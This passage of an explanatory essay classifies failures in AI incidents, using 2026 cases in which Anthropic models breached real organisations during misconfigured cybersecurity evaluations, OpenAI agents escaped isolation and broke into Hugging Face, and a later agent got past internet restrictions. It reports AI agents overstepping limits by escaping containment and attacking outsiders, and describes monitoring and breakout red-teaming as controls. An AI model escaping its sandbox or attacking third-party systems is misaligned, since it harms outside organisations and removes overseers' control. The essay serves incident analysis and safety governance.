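Each case needs a different remedy. Retraining clinicians won't help if the signature should have expired, nor will adding a rule if the hospital ignores its existing rules. The third and fourth cases can also turn into each other. A hospital that discovers in March that clinicians aren't reading the drafts has found a false assumption. If it promised to act on such findings and has done nothing by June, it has failed to comply.

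A single incident can involve several failures, so investigators should name the requirement before they classify each failure. In AISI's July test, for instance, nobody had given the agents a requirement to leave outsiders alone, but AISI still controlled their internet access.

### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The company had believed the evaluations were offline. The relevant requirement was that testing a model must not harm anyone outside the test.

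This failure is naturally classified as a false domain assumption, namely that the test environment had no connection to the internet. If that had been true, an attack inside the environment could have reached only simulated targets.

The word "misconfigured" leaves room for another reading. If the evaluation team was responsible for cutting the connection, isolation was part of the specification and someone failed to implement it. If the team relied on an environment that others had set up, isolation was an assumption about something it didn't control. In either case, a test that tries to reach an outside address before each run would reveal the mistake. If Anthropic did not require such a test, the failure could also be classed as a missing requirement.

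### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The classification of another incident, later in July, is more contentious. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. It relied on the isolated environment to keep everyone else safe.

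The requirement was the same as in Anthropic's case, and at first it failed in the same way. OpenAI assumed that the isolation would hold, and it didn't. The US agencies would presumably call this a control incident, a label that describes what the agents did rather than why the requirement failed.

The dispute is over what OpenAI knew. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the web by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

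A false assumption therefore explains what happened in May better than what happened in July. At least five weeks before the attack, some of OpenAI's staff had evidence that the isolation could fail. Either the company had no rule that such a discovery must stop further tests, or it had one and nobody followed it. The plan in its September guidelines to pause runs when a case breaks down suggests, but doesn't prove, that the earlier rule was missing or too weak.

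Critics also disagree with OpenAI about how deep the problem goes. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company treats the problem as mostly prosaic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, blames the culture of racing from launch to launch rather than a missing rule. In his view, the failure is closest to noncompliance, and new requirements would do little unless the company slowed down enough to follow them.

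Later events give Robinson's account some support. In September, another agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. By then, nobody at OpenAI could reasonably have taken isolation for granted. But this time the company paused training of its most capable models, and in November it wrote that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment so that engineers can find the gaps first.

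### Late notification

The duty to outsiders includes both containing an agent and telling them what it did to them. An affected party must learn of an incident in time to protect people and secure the evidence. This requirement was at stake when 84 days passed before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach.

This requirement was not yet a binding rule for AI developers in general. The US agencies did not publish their request that developers notify third parties until October, and compliance with it is voluntary. OpenAI's September guidelines also call for prompt notice to affected third parties, but they are the company's own. If a law or contract already obliged OpenAI to report the breach sooner, this case would count as noncompliance.

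The classification also depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach, since the 84 days are counted from the breach itself. If OpenAI learned of it on day 80, its monitoring failed but it reported quickly, whereas if it knew on day 10, it chose to delay the report.

Suppose a hospital's contract requires the integrator to report an incident within three days of confirming it. An integrator that takes 81 days to confirm a breach and three more to report it has complied, but the hospital has waited 84 days. The clause would protect patients better if it required a first warning within a day of any credible sign of a breach, limited how long the investigation could take, and required a copy of the relevant logs before anyone deletes them.
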